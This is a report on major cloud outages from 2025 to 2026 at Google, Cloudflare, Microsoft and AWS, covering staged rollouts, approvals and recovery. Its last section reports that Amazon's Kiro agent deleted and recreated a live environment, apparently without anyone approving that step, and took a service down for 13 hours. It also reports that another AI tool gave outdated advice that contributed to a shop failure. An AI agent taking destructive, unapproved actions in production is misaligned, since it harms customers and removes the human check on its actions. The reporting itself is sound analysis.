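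Google concluded that a feature flag would have caught the fault before it reached customers, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*. A feature flag lets engineers turn on new code for a few projects or regions at a time, and Google starts with its own internal projects. But the flag would have exposed this fault only if a policy that used the new code had arrived while the feature was still limited to those projects. If engineers had seen no problems and turned it on everywhere by early June, the blank fields would have caused the same crash. Google also said the code lacked proper error handling. Code that rejected a blank policy and kept using the previous one would have kept working no matter when the policy arrived.

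### A longer file at Cloudflare

Cloudflare scores each request to its customers' websites for how likely it is to come from a bot. The model that calculates the score uses a "feature file", a list of the traits to examine. A program generates a new file every five minutes by querying a database, and Cloudflare sends it to all its servers so that the scores keep up with new kinds of bot.

At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions in that database. They wanted to improve security and make it harder for one user's bad query to affect others. An account that Cloudflare (2025) published the same day explains how this broke websites:

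1. Users of the database could now see the column names of some underlying tables as well as those of the main ones.
2. The query behind the feature file asked for the columns of a table without specifying which database the table was in, so it now received duplicates.
3. The program treated every name as a feature, and the file roughly doubled in size.
4. Cloudflare's distribution system sent the longer file to servers worldwide.
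5. The servers had reserved memory for at most 200 features. The file contained more, the code had no safe way to handle that, and the program that carries customers' traffic crashed.

Cloudflare normally used about 60 features. Doubling that gives only 120, so the published figures don't fully explain how the file passed 200.

Cloudflare does not say who approved the permission change or what that person could see. The change did what it was meant to do, and someone who knew the database well could reasonably have approved it. To recognise the danger, a reviewer would also have had to know about one query in the bot-detection software and a memory limit in the traffic software.

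Engineers were applying the new permissions to one part of the database at a time. This gradual rollout did not protect the websites, because every feature file went to the whole network no matter which part had produced it. It also made the fault harder to find, because Cloudflare's servers received a bad file and failed when the query ran on an updated part, but might receive a good one and recover five minutes later.

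Cloudflare describes this cycle of failure and recovery as very unusual for an internal error, and its engineers at first suspected an attack. An attack seemed more likely because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to go down at the same time.

By Cloudflare's timeline, errors began at 11:28 and an automated test detected them three minutes later. The team first tried to repair a storage service that was showing symptoms. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the trigger, and at 14:30 they had an older copy in place worldwide. The last services recovered at 17:06. Most customers were therefore affected for about three hours, although Cloudflare later gave the duration as two hours and ten minutes. It was the company's worst outage since 2019.

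Amazon and Rogers both responded to their outages by adding limits, but a limit contributed to Cloudflare's outage. The limit of 200 features kept the software from using too much memory, but the code crashed when the file exceeded it. A limit protects a service only if programmers also decide what the software should do when the limit is exceeded. Cloudflare's servers could have rejected the new file and kept the old one.

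### A testing tool switched off in December

Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare was trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React. Its firewall stored up to 128 kilobytes of each request in memory for inspection. Engineers began raising this limit to one megabyte, in stages, so that attackers could not hide malicious code beyond the inspected portion.

During the rollout, the engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at that moment and customers' traffic did not depend on it, so they turned it off with a "killswitch", a mechanism for quickly disabling a firewall rule that is causing trouble. According to Cloudflare (2025), they followed a standard procedure that had helped in several earlier incidents.

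The killswitch had no staged rollout. Engineers used it at 08:47 UTC on 5 December, and it took effect on every server within a minute. The testing tool relied on a rule that made the firewall run another set of rules, and nobody had used the killswitch on that kind of rule before. The firewall correctly skipped the other set, but then tried to read its results, which did not exist, and returned an error to the visitor. The bug had been in the code for many years.

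Automated alerts arrived at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and the reversal reached the whole network within a minute. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) used measurements from outside Cloudflare and put the outage at about 08:48 to 09:10. The outage affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare carries.

Cloudflare gradually rolled out the larger memory limit, which changed how servers handled customers' requests. Turning off an unused tool looked much less risky, so Cloudflare did it everywhere at once. Like CrowdStrike with its content files, Cloudflare had one route for changes it considered dangerous and a faster one for the rest. An approver who asked whether anyone still needed the tool would have been reassured to hear, correctly, that no one did.

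Cloudflare was also moving customers from an older version of its traffic software to a newer one, and neither version was consistently safer. In November the newer version returned errors, while the older one gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also blocked people. In December only the older version failed.

### A bad configuration saved as the last good one

Microsoft already released customers' settings in stages before its outage of 29 October 2025. Azure Front Door, its service for delivering and protecting websites, has more than 200 locations. When customers change a setting, the control plane translates it into data for the servers there. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, describe how a protection system called ConfigShield sends the data first to a few test locations, then to progressively larger groups. It continues only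 if errors and delays stay within strict limits. Once a configuration has reached every location, ConfigShield saves it as the "last known good" copy, which engineers can restore if something breaks later.

On 29 October, a particular sequence of customers' changes, handled by two versions of the control plane software, produced data that the servers could not safely process. The servers loaded it and kept serving websites normally, so every health check passed. Each server then began clearing the previous configuration from its memory in the background. A bug in how it tracked which data was still in use crashed the program that managed the server, which stopped all of the server's traffic.

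The rollout had finished by then, and ConfigShield had replaced its last good copy with the bad configuration. The system had been designed to reach every location in five to ten minutes, which left little time to watch each stage. If a rollout has five two-minute stages, and servers crash 15 minutes after receiving a bad configuration, all the servers will have the configuration before the first one crashes, so no stage will show a fault.

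The outage lasted from 15:41 UTC until 00:05 the next day, according to Cambrionix's *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption* (2025), a notice from one of Microsoft's customers. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* reports that Microsoft began investigating at 16:15 and moved its own management website off Front Door at 17:26. A crashed server had to reload hundreds of thousands of customers' configurations when it restarted, which took about four and a half hours.

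Microsoft at first blamed the outage on "an inadvertent tenant configuration change" (a tenant is a customer's account), which suggests that someone made a mistake. Tiwari and colleagues later attributed it to defects in Microsoft's own software, which makes the case more like Fastly's outage in 2021.

Front Door had also failed on 9 October, three weeks before the outage that followed a mistaken automated approval. In the earlier case, ConfigShield's automated check had correctly blocked some incompatible data, which then became stuck. Engineers cleaned it up by hand in a way that bypassed ConfigShield, and the data moved on to the next stage and crashed some servers. Microsoft puts the effect on availability at about 6% in Europe and 16% in Africa.

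Microsoft has since made it impossible to bypass ConfigShield, even for cleanup work, according to Tiwari and colleagues. Servers now finish all their processing before they report success, so a fault of this kind should appear within ten seconds at each stage. If the program in charge crashes, the rest of the server keeps working with its existing configuration. Microsoft also added stages and longer waits, and a customer's change now takes about 45 minutes to reach every location.

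Another safeguard, planned for January 2026, was the Food Taster, a separate process on each server. It loads every new configuration first and serves no customers, so a bad configuration should crash only the Food Taster.

### Two automated processes at AWS

DynamoDB is a database service that many of Amazon's other cloud services use. Those services use its DNS record to find which load balancers to contact, and software updates the record continually as Amazon adds machines or hardware fails. One program, the Planner, writes plans that list the load balancers to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. They run independently in separate groups of data centres so that updates continue if one copy fails.

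AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two Enactors emptied DynamoDB's address record on 19 October 2025 in Northern Virginia, the region of the 2017 S3 outage. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, then ran unusually slowly. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans. A faster Enactor applied one of these and began deleting plans that were long out of date. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new plan with its old one, which the faster Enactor deleted as obsolete. This removed every address for DynamoDB in the region. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare takes down half the internet* notes that AWS never explained the slow Enactor's delay.

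The slow Enactor's check was a kind of automated approval. It was correct when the Enactor made it but out of date by the time the change took effect. A person's approval can go out of date in the same way if the system changes between the decision and the release. Repeating the check just before applying the change avoids this, provided nothing else can change in between.

People had designed and approved the automation, but nobody decided to empty this record. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of such records, too many for people to approve each update. People had to repair this one manually because the deletion left the Enactors unable to apply any further plans.

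The record became empty at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers found the cause 50 minutes later and had restored all the addresses by 2:25 a.m. The system that manages Amazon's virtual machines then tried to reconnect to all of its physical servers, but there were so many that its attempts timed out before it could finish, which created more work. Amazon had no established procedure for this, so engineers experimented carefully before they limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system. A backlog of network settings caused further failures, and the event ended at 2:20 p.m., 14 and a half hours after it began.

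AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans. It also decided to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, because false failures had taken working equipment out of service during the recovery.

### The distance between approval and harm

The table compares the last relevant step that people or an established process had let through with what happened afterwards.

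| Outage | Approved step | What came between it and the harm | Spread | Detection | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 12 June | New code for quota checks | 14 days, until a policy with blank fields used the code | Seconds | Within 2 minutes | Most regions within 2 hours |
| AWS, 19–20 October | None for the deletion | Not applicable | Immediate, in one region | Not published; cause found in 50 minutes | 2 hours 37 minutes for DNS; 14 hours 32 minutes in all |
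| Azure, 29 October | Customers' changes to their own settings | Translation, a staged rollout and a background task | Designed to take 5–10 minutes | Within 34 minutes | 8 hours 24 minutes |
| Cloudflare, 18 November | A database permission | 23 minutes, a query and a generated file | Seconds for each file | 3 minutes | 3 hours for most services |
| Cloudflare, 5 December | Turning off a testing tool | A firewall rule that had never been switched off | 1 minute | 3 minutes | 25 minutes |

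Approval is unlikely to catch many faults of this kind, because they lie outside the change being approved. A reviewer could have read the permission change line by line and found nothing to correct. Tracing its consequences would have required several correct predictions. A reviewer with an 80% chance of predicting each of four steps correctly has about a 41% chance of getting all four right.

The AWS outage shows that a system can do the same kind of damage even when no approved change came shortly before it. An organisation that required its engineers to get approval for every change could still lose a service this way, because the programs keep acting after the last approval.

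A program can check the data it receives without predicting where that data came from. In May 2026 Cloudflare found that both of its outages stemmed from code that assumed its inputs would always be valid. Google's blank fields exposed the same assumption. Checking data where the program receives it would work much as a limit at Knight's order router would have.

Such a check would not have been enough at Microsoft, where the servers accepted the configuration and crashed only later. The Food Taster goes further by running the configuration before any traffic depends on it. Its results are reliable only to the extent that it resembles a working server, and because it serves no customers, it may miss faults that appear only with real traffic.

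### Why some changes still have to be fast

Each company had a reason for sending changes out quickly. Bots change their behaviour to avoid detection, so Cloudflare wanted its bot scores to change too. Amazon has to update its DNS records when hardware fails. Microsoft says that changes to customers' own settings are normally expected to spread within five to ten minutes in its industry, and it planned to bring its own time back down from 45 minutes once the Food Taster was running.

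Fast channels also shorten repairs. Cloudflare's December reversal reached every server in only a minute. Stopping changes altogether can disrupt customers too. Microsoft blocked configuration changes on Front Door from 29 October to 5 November while it added safeguards, so customers could not update their settings in the usual way. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* notes the cost of building staged rollout for every kind of configuration.

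But security data does not always need to travel so quickly. Microsoft updates Front Door's shared attack signatures and lists of suspicious addresses daily, in several stages, and waits more than 12 hours to see whether the updates cause trouble. Cloudflare sent out a new feature file every five minutes. The two kinds of data are different, and neither company's account includes a measure of how much protection the faster schedule adds, so nobody can say whether it justified the risk of sending each file to every server at once.

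### Code Orange

On 19 December 2025 Cloudflare announced a programme called Code Orange: Fail Small, which took priority over all other work. The company had declared a Code Orange only once before. It promised to release configuration changes in stages, as it already did with code. It also promised to make its programs fail less badly and to give engineers better access to their tools during an outage. It aimed to have staged configuration releases in place for every live system by the end of March 2026.

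Cloudflare declared the programme complete on 1 May 2026. It had built a tool called Snapstone, which packages configuration changes, releases them gradually and reverses them automatically if servers become unhealthy. Snapstone can handle both a generated data file, like the one in November, and a switch, like the one in December. Cloudflare says changes now go out this way "in most cases", which is less than the full coverage it had promised. It had identified the riskiest kinds of configuration and can add others as it recognises the danger, but the December switch showed that a dangerous setting can look trivial.

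If a server can't read a new file, it now keeps the old one. If there is no old one, the bot-detection software lets traffic through anyway. Cloudflare also created backup ways to log in to 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised using them on 7 April.

Cloudflare wrote its engineering standards into a set of rules that AI tools use to review all of its code. If code might break a rule, people have to review it again. Cloudflare claims that these rules would have turned both outages into "rejected merge requests", meaning changes refused before they entered the shared code. That is plausible for the November outage. But the faulty code behind the December outage was many years old, so a rule could have prevented that outage only if it had existed when someone wrote the code, or if Cloudflare had searched its existing code for violations.

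### An outage caused by the repair programme

Code Orange itself caused an outage on 20 February 2026. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces them to other networks through BGP. Employees used to remove blocks of these addresses by hand when customers asked. Cloudflare considered this risky and, as part of Code Orange, wrote software to do it. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) noted that a system meant to improve reliability had contributed to the incident.

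The program was supposed to query the address database for prefixes awaiting deletion. According to *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026), its query included the filter for those prefixes but gave it no value, and the database software treated an empty value as no filter. The database therefore returned every prefix, and the program began deleting them.

Engineers had reviewed and tested the code, concentrating on deletions requested by customers, which worked. They did not test the program acting on its own, and the test data was not realistic enough to reveal the mistake. The code was merged into the shared codebase on 5 February and went live 15 days later.

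The deletions began at 17:56 UTC. Cloudflare's engineers became involved at 18:13, and at 18:46 one of them identified the program and stopped it. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 customer prefixes. At that average rate of 22 a minute, it would have needed more than three hours to withdraw them all. Stopping the program after 50 minutes therefore still saved three-quarters of the prefixes, which would have been impossible with the feature file or the killswitch. The pace was slow because the program worked through a list, and nobody had chosen it as a safeguard.

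Restoring the prefixes took another four hours and 17 minutes. Some customers restored their own by re-announcing their addresses through Cloudflare's control panel, which still sent such changes out immediately. About 300 prefixes had also lost the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's services, which engineers had to restore by hand. Tuber and Trumic give the total duration as six hours and seven minutes, but their timeline adds up to an hour less.

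The February outage only partly tested Code Orange, because staged release had not yet reached the address system. Cloudflare was still building a way to save snapshots of the address data, release them gradually and return to an earlier one. It also planned a circuit breaker that would halt deletions if they became too fast or too widespread. Both would have helped even if nobody had noticed the missing value. The outage also showed a risk in Code Orange's method, because replacing a risky manual task with a program removed the person who might have questioned why every customer appeared to be leaving at once.

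### When a pause ends

Microsoft had a different problem with staged rollout on 30 September 2026. Its network gateways, which connect customers' own networks to Azure, normally receive operating system updates gradually. A temporary restriction had paused updates for a group of gateways. When the restriction expired, many updates resumed within a short time, and the restarting gateways all requested their configuration from the control plane. An earlier change had made each request slower to process, and the combined load overwhelmed the control plane in parts of 33 regions.

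Microsoft's *Azure status history* also describes a health check that marked gateways as healthy too early. Gateways usually run in pairs so that one can work while the other restarts. The first gateway passed the check before it had recovered its configuration, so the update moved on to the second, and some customers lost both. Monitoring detected the lost connections after 13 minutes. Engineers paused the updates after 75 minutes, and the incident ended after five hours and 45 minutes.

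This incident did not involve Front Door, so it did not test the safeguards Microsoft had added there. This time, a saved copy helped. Affected gateways failed to get a new configuration for about 30 minutes, then automatically returned to the last good one stored on the machine.

Pausing the updates was presumably a cautious decision, but it led to harm when the pause ended and software released the accumulated work. Microsoft now plans to resume paused updates in stages. An organisation that holds changes for human approval could cause the same kind of surge if it approves a large backlog and its software starts all the changes at once.

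## The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, many users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, lost access to their mailboxes for almost 24 hours. The failure began in gateway servers, which receive connections to Microsoft 365 and pass them on to the right service. A change to these servers contained a defect. Microsoft had released the change in stages from July, and it had run worldwide for more than three months without visible harm.

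The outage disrupted more than email. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reported that British hospitals cancelled some operations and that courts in Singapore and the Philippines had problems. It also cited an estimate by the Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, that the outage cost about $7 billion.

### A change that passed every stage

Microsoft's staged releases had failed before, in a simpler way. ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage* describes a change Microsoft made to its sign-in service in September 2020. Such changes normally went to a test group without customer data, then through four more groups over several days. A defect in the release software sent this one to every group at once. Automatic rollback also failed because the release software's records were corrupted.

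In 2026 the release process worked as designed. Microsoft wrote in its preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*, that the update "went through safe deployment and saturated globally over several weeks". Anyone deciding whether to continue the rollout would have seen passing load tests and healthy servers. In October 2025, Azure Front Door's rollout stages had been too short to reveal its fault, but the 2026 fault stayed hidden even though the rollout took weeks.

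### More cores, longer queues

Microsoft published its final report, the *Post Incident Report* (2026), on 20 November. It traces the outage to a Windows defect in a configuration that Exchange Online used and standard Windows did not. The defect caused lock contention under heavy load.

A lock lets tasks that run at the same time share data safely by allowing only one to hold it at a time while the others wait. Contention occurs when many tasks need the lock at once. At Microsoft, this happened in a Windows process that handled incoming connections, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. Requests built up until the server ran out of processor time and memory.

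A server with more processor cores can run more tasks at once, so more of them can be waiting for the same lock. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each connection needs the lock for ten microseconds. The lock can then serve at most 100,000 connections a second, however many cores the server has. If each core can do the rest of the work for 7,500 connections a second, an eight-core server can handle 60,000, which is below the lock's limit. A 32-core server could otherwise handle 240,000, but the lock limits it to 100,000.

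A load test on the smaller server would therefore show nothing unusual. Microsoft's tests had concentrated on weaker hardware with fewer cores, according to a post by Charles Lamanna, the executive vice-president who summarised the preliminary findings, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). The tests also used different traffic from the live service. In this case the newest machines were the most vulnerable, although engineers usually expect weaker ones to fail first.

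### Three ordinary conditions

Microsoft 365 has two separate gateway systems so that services can move from one to the other when something goes wrong. At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, a routing problem in Microsoft's US East region caused timeouts in Teams, its chat and meeting service. Software automatically moved Teams to the gateway that carried Exchange Online, where nearly 14% of capacity was out of service. North American traffic reached its daily peak about 15 hours later.

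According to Microsoft, these conditions would not have caused a disruption without the defect, even together. The defect effectively lowered the load that a server could survive. Suppose servers normally carry 60% of the load at which the defect makes them fail. Removing 14% of the servers raises the load on the rest to about 70%. If Teams then raises the load by a fifth and the daily peak raises it by another fifth, it just passes 100%. If any one of the three is missing, the load stays below 87%. This example is simplified, because Teams changed the pattern of traffic as well as the amount.

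Microsoft's accounts differ on why capacity was missing. Lamanna blamed "an unrelated issue from the previous day", while the final report gives planned maintenance as the cause. IBTimes UK adds that Microsoft was installing the latest version of the service at the time. The difference matters because staff could perhaps have postponed or paused maintenance once Teams had moved, but not a fault.

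In its first explanation, quoted by IBTimes Australia, the company gave a different account again, blaming an earlier "network capacity upgrade" and "a recent network change". The second phrase may refer to the Teams move, but the later reports trace the defect to a software fix, not a capacity upgrade. The company also said in that statement that the outage was "not related to cyber or AI". After the final report, El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) also reported that Microsoft had ruled out both an attack and AI tools.

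### Redirected traffic

When a gateway server stops responding, Microsoft's traffic software sends its users to other servers. This normally hides the failure from users, and Lamanna said it "happens often", according to Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage*. On 12 November the remaining servers had the same defect, so each failure made the next more likely, which engineers call a cascading failure. If half of a group of servers stop and all their users move to the others, each remaining server receives twice as much traffic, and if 80% stop, each receives five times as much.

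In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Lamanna's summary applied this figure to the whole gateway, but the final report applies it only to North America, although the outage was worldwide.

Microsoft had divided the gateway into thousands of capacity units, and the separation between units and between regions should have contained the failure. It did not, "due to a separate issue" that Lamanna left unexplained, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*. When North American capacity ran out, traffic moved to other regions and overloaded servers there too.

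Microsoft had released the faulty change slowly, and by 12 November it was already everywhere. The overload spread that day, at a speed unrelated to the pace of the release.

### Three hours to understand the load

The times below come from El Cronista, Information Age and 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 01:07 | Teams moves to the gateway that carries Exchange Online |
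| 16:20 | The main outage begins, and engineers receive a high-priority alert at about this time |
| 19:20 | Engineers establish that servers are missing and overall traffic has not surged |
| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers have reversed the July change on part of the capacity |
| 16:10 | The effects on customers end |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

Microsoft detected the main outage almost at once, but some servers had already begun to fail in the hours after Teams moved. Returning Teams to the other gateway at that point might have prevented the outage, if that gateway could handle it. But the system routinely worked around isolated failures, so they were hard to recognise as a warning. Amanda Silver, a Microsoft vice-president, later relayed Lamanna's remark that the component had gone through "roughly ten years" worth of acceptable failures.

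The diagnosis took three hours, partly because a shortage of servers looks like a surge in demand. In both cases, each working server receives far more requests than usual. Silver described the response as a "fog of war", in which engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 Teams chats and diagnostic data was spread across several systems.

### Undoing a change from July

Microsoft's usual ways to reverse a change were rollback, feature flags and "flighting", its term for giving a version only to selected groups. Lamanna said none of them could quickly undo a defect that was several months old. This was probably because by November the previous version contained the defect too. Going back to a version from before July would also have removed fixes installed since.

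Removing the trigger had ended Fastly's outage in 2021, but it was not enough to end Microsoft's. Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive moved to the other gateway and recovered earlier, but Exchange Online could not move. Its servers failed again soon after restarting because they still had the defect and immediately received the waiting traffic. Microsoft had not designed its automatic recovery for a failure so broad that few healthy servers remained to share the work.

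Engineers wrote an update that returned only the affected code to its earlier state, as Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reported. El Cronista lists five steps for each server:

1. Take it out of service.
2. Restart it from its failed state.
3. Install the update.
4. Restart it again.
5. Return it to service.

They worked on large groups of servers at a time, sometimes more than half of a region. This release was much faster than the one in July, and a new mistake could have done great damage. But the queue was large enough to overwhelm a small group of servers when it came back. Most of the servers were also already down, so there was less for a cautious rollout to protect.

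Exchange Online also retried delayed messages for 48 hours instead of 24. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reported that no email was lost, while Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) relayed a report that some never arrived. IBTimes UK explains the difference by citing Microsoft's statement that every queued business message arrived, but some messages to consumer mailboxes that had been inactive for more than 30 days expired.

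### Faults that a slower release would miss

In the simple model of harm, every fault shows up in the first stage. The July defect appeared only under an unusual combination of conditions, and waiting longer is an inefficient way to encounter such a combination.

Suppose Teams moves to this gateway on one day in 100, and capacity is this short on one day in ten. If the two are independent, both happen on one day in 1,000. A 30-day rollout then has about a 3% chance of including such a day, and a 100-day rollout has less than a 10% chance. Microsoft would have had to spread the rollout over nearly two years to have a 50% chance.

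If the conditions had coincided during the rollout, the damage would probably have been smaller. Some of a failed server's traffic would have gone to servers without the change, which could have absorbed more of it. This protection weakened with each stage of the rollout and ended when the last server received the change. Microsoft's second gateway gave more lasting protection. Lamanna described the two systems as "independent and heterogeneous", and the services that could use both recovered sooner. But running two different systems costs more, and each needs enough spare capacity to take over work from the other.

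An approver in July could have asked whether the load tests included the newest servers in the fleet, which were already in use. No approver could have known that a routing fault would move Teams on 12 November, or how much capacity would be missing that day, but the question didn't depend on knowing either. To expose the contention, the tests would have needed realistic traffic as well as the newer servers.

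### Partitions and a one-hour target

Microsoft plans to change how it distributes traffic so that failures do not cascade, according to Windows Central. It also plans to make failure zones smaller, partition gateway capacity and change how Teams responds to failures. 365Fanatic notes that some of the work will continue into 2027 and some has no date yet.

If they work this time, partitions would limit how many servers an overload can reach, whatever defect causes it. But a region at its daily peak could no longer borrow as much idle capacity from elsewhere, so Microsoft would have to keep more spare servers or accept more small local failures in exchange for fewer worldwide ones.

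Internal memos also describe load shedding, in which an overloaded server refuses some requests with an error so that it can keep answering the rest. If engineers base the server's connection limit on a test that missed the defect, they may set it too high. In the example with the lock, a server with a limit of 150,000 connections a second would still fail, because the lock can handle only 100,000. A server that starts refusing requests when its queue grows would avoid this failure, even if no one knew about the lock.

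Claims Journal's *Microsoft Declares 'Code Red' After Historic Outage, Internal Memos Show* (2026) reported on 24 November that the memos were part of a "Code Red" drive to overhaul how Microsoft prevents and responds to major failures. Microsoft wants to resolve future incidents worldwide within an hour, and plans to use AI agents to help engineers analyse data on the health of its systems.

Jason Henderson, who runs the core Microsoft 365 business, set a separate one-hour target for urgent security fixes, measured from detecting the problem to safely installing the fix worldwide. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Declares Internal 'Code Red' to Resolve Future Outages* reports that he complained urgent fixes took too long to deploy. One had recently taken five to six days to roll out worldwide.

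If a release goes out in six equal stages over an hour, each stage lasts ten minutes. That is long enough to reveal a fault like Cloudflare's in 2019, but far too short to reveal one that appears only at the daily peak, unless the release coincides with that peak. Microsoft would have to rely on its new partitions to contain any fault the shorter stages miss.

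## Amazon's AI-assisted changes and the disputed sign-off rule, 2025 to 2026

CrowdStrike and Microsoft both said AI had not caused their outages. Amazon and the press disagree about what part AI tools played in two episodes. In December 2025 an AI tool called Kiro reportedly deleted and rebuilt the system behind an AWS cost-reporting service, which was down for 13 hours. In March 2026 Amazon's online shop failed several times in a week, once for nearly six hours.

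The Financial Times then reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes, meaning changes that an AI tool wrote, proposed or carried out for a person. Amazon denied introducing such a rule.

These failures were narrower than the global outages. The December interruption affected one AWS service in China, and the March failures affected only Amazon's own shop.

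### Kiro and the deleted environment

In July 2025, AWS launched Kiro, an agent that can write code and carry out a series of actions for an engineer. According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, which cited four people familiar with the matter, engineers let Kiro make some changes in mid-December. Its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the resources the service ran on. That can be a sensible way to clear a fault in a test system, but in a live system customers lose the service until the rebuild is finished.

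Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", not AI. It called the interruption brief, without giving its length, and said only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, was affected, in one of 39 regions. It also said that no customer had contacted the company about it. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes a spokesperson who placed the fault in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. Corey Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, thought this understated the damage. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026), he wrote that Cost Explorer had failed for AWS's entire mainland China operation.

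The newspaper also reported an earlier disruption involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon first told the newspaper that both incidents were user error and that the earlier one had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". It later published a reply calling the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The two statements are compatible if the earlier incident disrupted only internal systems.

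### Who approved the deletion

AWS told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action unless the user has configured it differently. The engineer had been using a role, or set of permissions, that was broader than expected. This explains how Kiro could delete the environment, but not why nobody stopped it. Amazon did not say whether the engineer had approved the deletion or had set Kiro to act without asking. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which fits the second possibility. If so, nobody approved the deletion itself, and the case is not evidence of how well people judge what an AI tool proposes.

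Employees also told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. They said such changes normally required a second person's approval, but the engineers in these two incidents had not needed it. Amazon did not address this directly, but said it had since added "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the live system. Perhaps a second approval had been customary but no software had enforced it for the engineers' role. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counted as a peer, or whether it meant access for AI agents.

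Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or with a manual command. A person with the same role would also have had permission to delete the environment, but that doesn't show a person would have chosen to. Amazon told the Financial Times it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but a fair comparison would require the number of changes and failures both with and without them.

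### A bad week for the shop

On 5 March 2026, Amazon customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for nearly six hours. Amazon blamed a "software code deployment". More than 22,000 people reported problems to Downdetector, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). The outage was one of four high-severity incidents in a week.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the shop's technology, asked staff to attend a normally optional weekly meeting on 10 March to examine the failures. The Financial Times, in an article reposted by SoylentNews (2026), quoted a briefing note for the meeting that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The note also mentioned new uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*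 (Roytburg, 2026) adds that the reference to AI-assisted changes was deleted before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. The deletion does not show whether the reference was wrong.

Amazon responded that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had allowed a user error to have a broader impact than it should have.

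Much of Amazon's answer is consistent with the briefing note. An engineer who follows an AI tool's advice makes an AI-assisted change even if the tool writes no code. The note also concerned a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's answer covered about a week. But "unrelated to AI" is hard to accept, because the bad advice contributed to the failure, along with the outdated wiki and the lack of a limit.

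Amazon did not say which incident involved the wiki. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, says that Q helped trigger a failure on 2 March, when customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. If only one incident involved AI, it was probably this one. The longer outage on 5 March followed a change released without the formal documentation and approval process.

| Incident | What let the change through | Reported role of AI | Reported effect |
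|---|---|---|---|
| Cost Explorer, December 2025 | An engineer's overly broad permissions | Kiro deleted and recreated the environment | One service unavailable for 13 hours |
| Shop, 2 March 2026 | Not published | Q helped trigger the failure | 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders |
| Shop, 5 March 2026 | A release that bypassed formal approval | None, if the 2 March failure was the only one involving AI | 6.3 million lost orders in an outage of nearly six hours |

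By these figures, the change that bypassed approval led to more than 50 times as many lost orders as the failure linked to Q. Two news organisations published the figures, and Amazon neither confirmed nor disputed them in its published reply. None of these accounts shows how quickly engineers detected each fault.

### Was there a sign-off rule?

The Financial Times attributed the sign-off rule to Treadwell in a paraphrase, although it quoted other parts of his email directly. Other publications repeated the rule as fact. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* pointed out that Amazon had always reviewed code, so the rule's new element would be a separate approval for AI-generated code.

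Amazon told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes. In its published reply, it also called reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools "false" and noted that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

Amazon did reportedly tighten approval in another way. The internal documents that NDTV describes set out a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which can directly affect shoppers. Engineers had to get two people to review each code change to these systems and had to record the change in an internal approval tool. Software also checked each change against Amazon's central reliability rules. Treadwell called the measures temporary and said they would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shop.

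These requirements depended on the system being changed, not on whether AI had helped write the code. Amazon could therefore have introduced them and still truthfully denied creating a rule for AI-assisted changes. This would reconcile most of the reports, though not the line about junior and mid-level engineers. Treadwell may have proposed that rule and then dropped it, or the newspaper may have misunderstood him.

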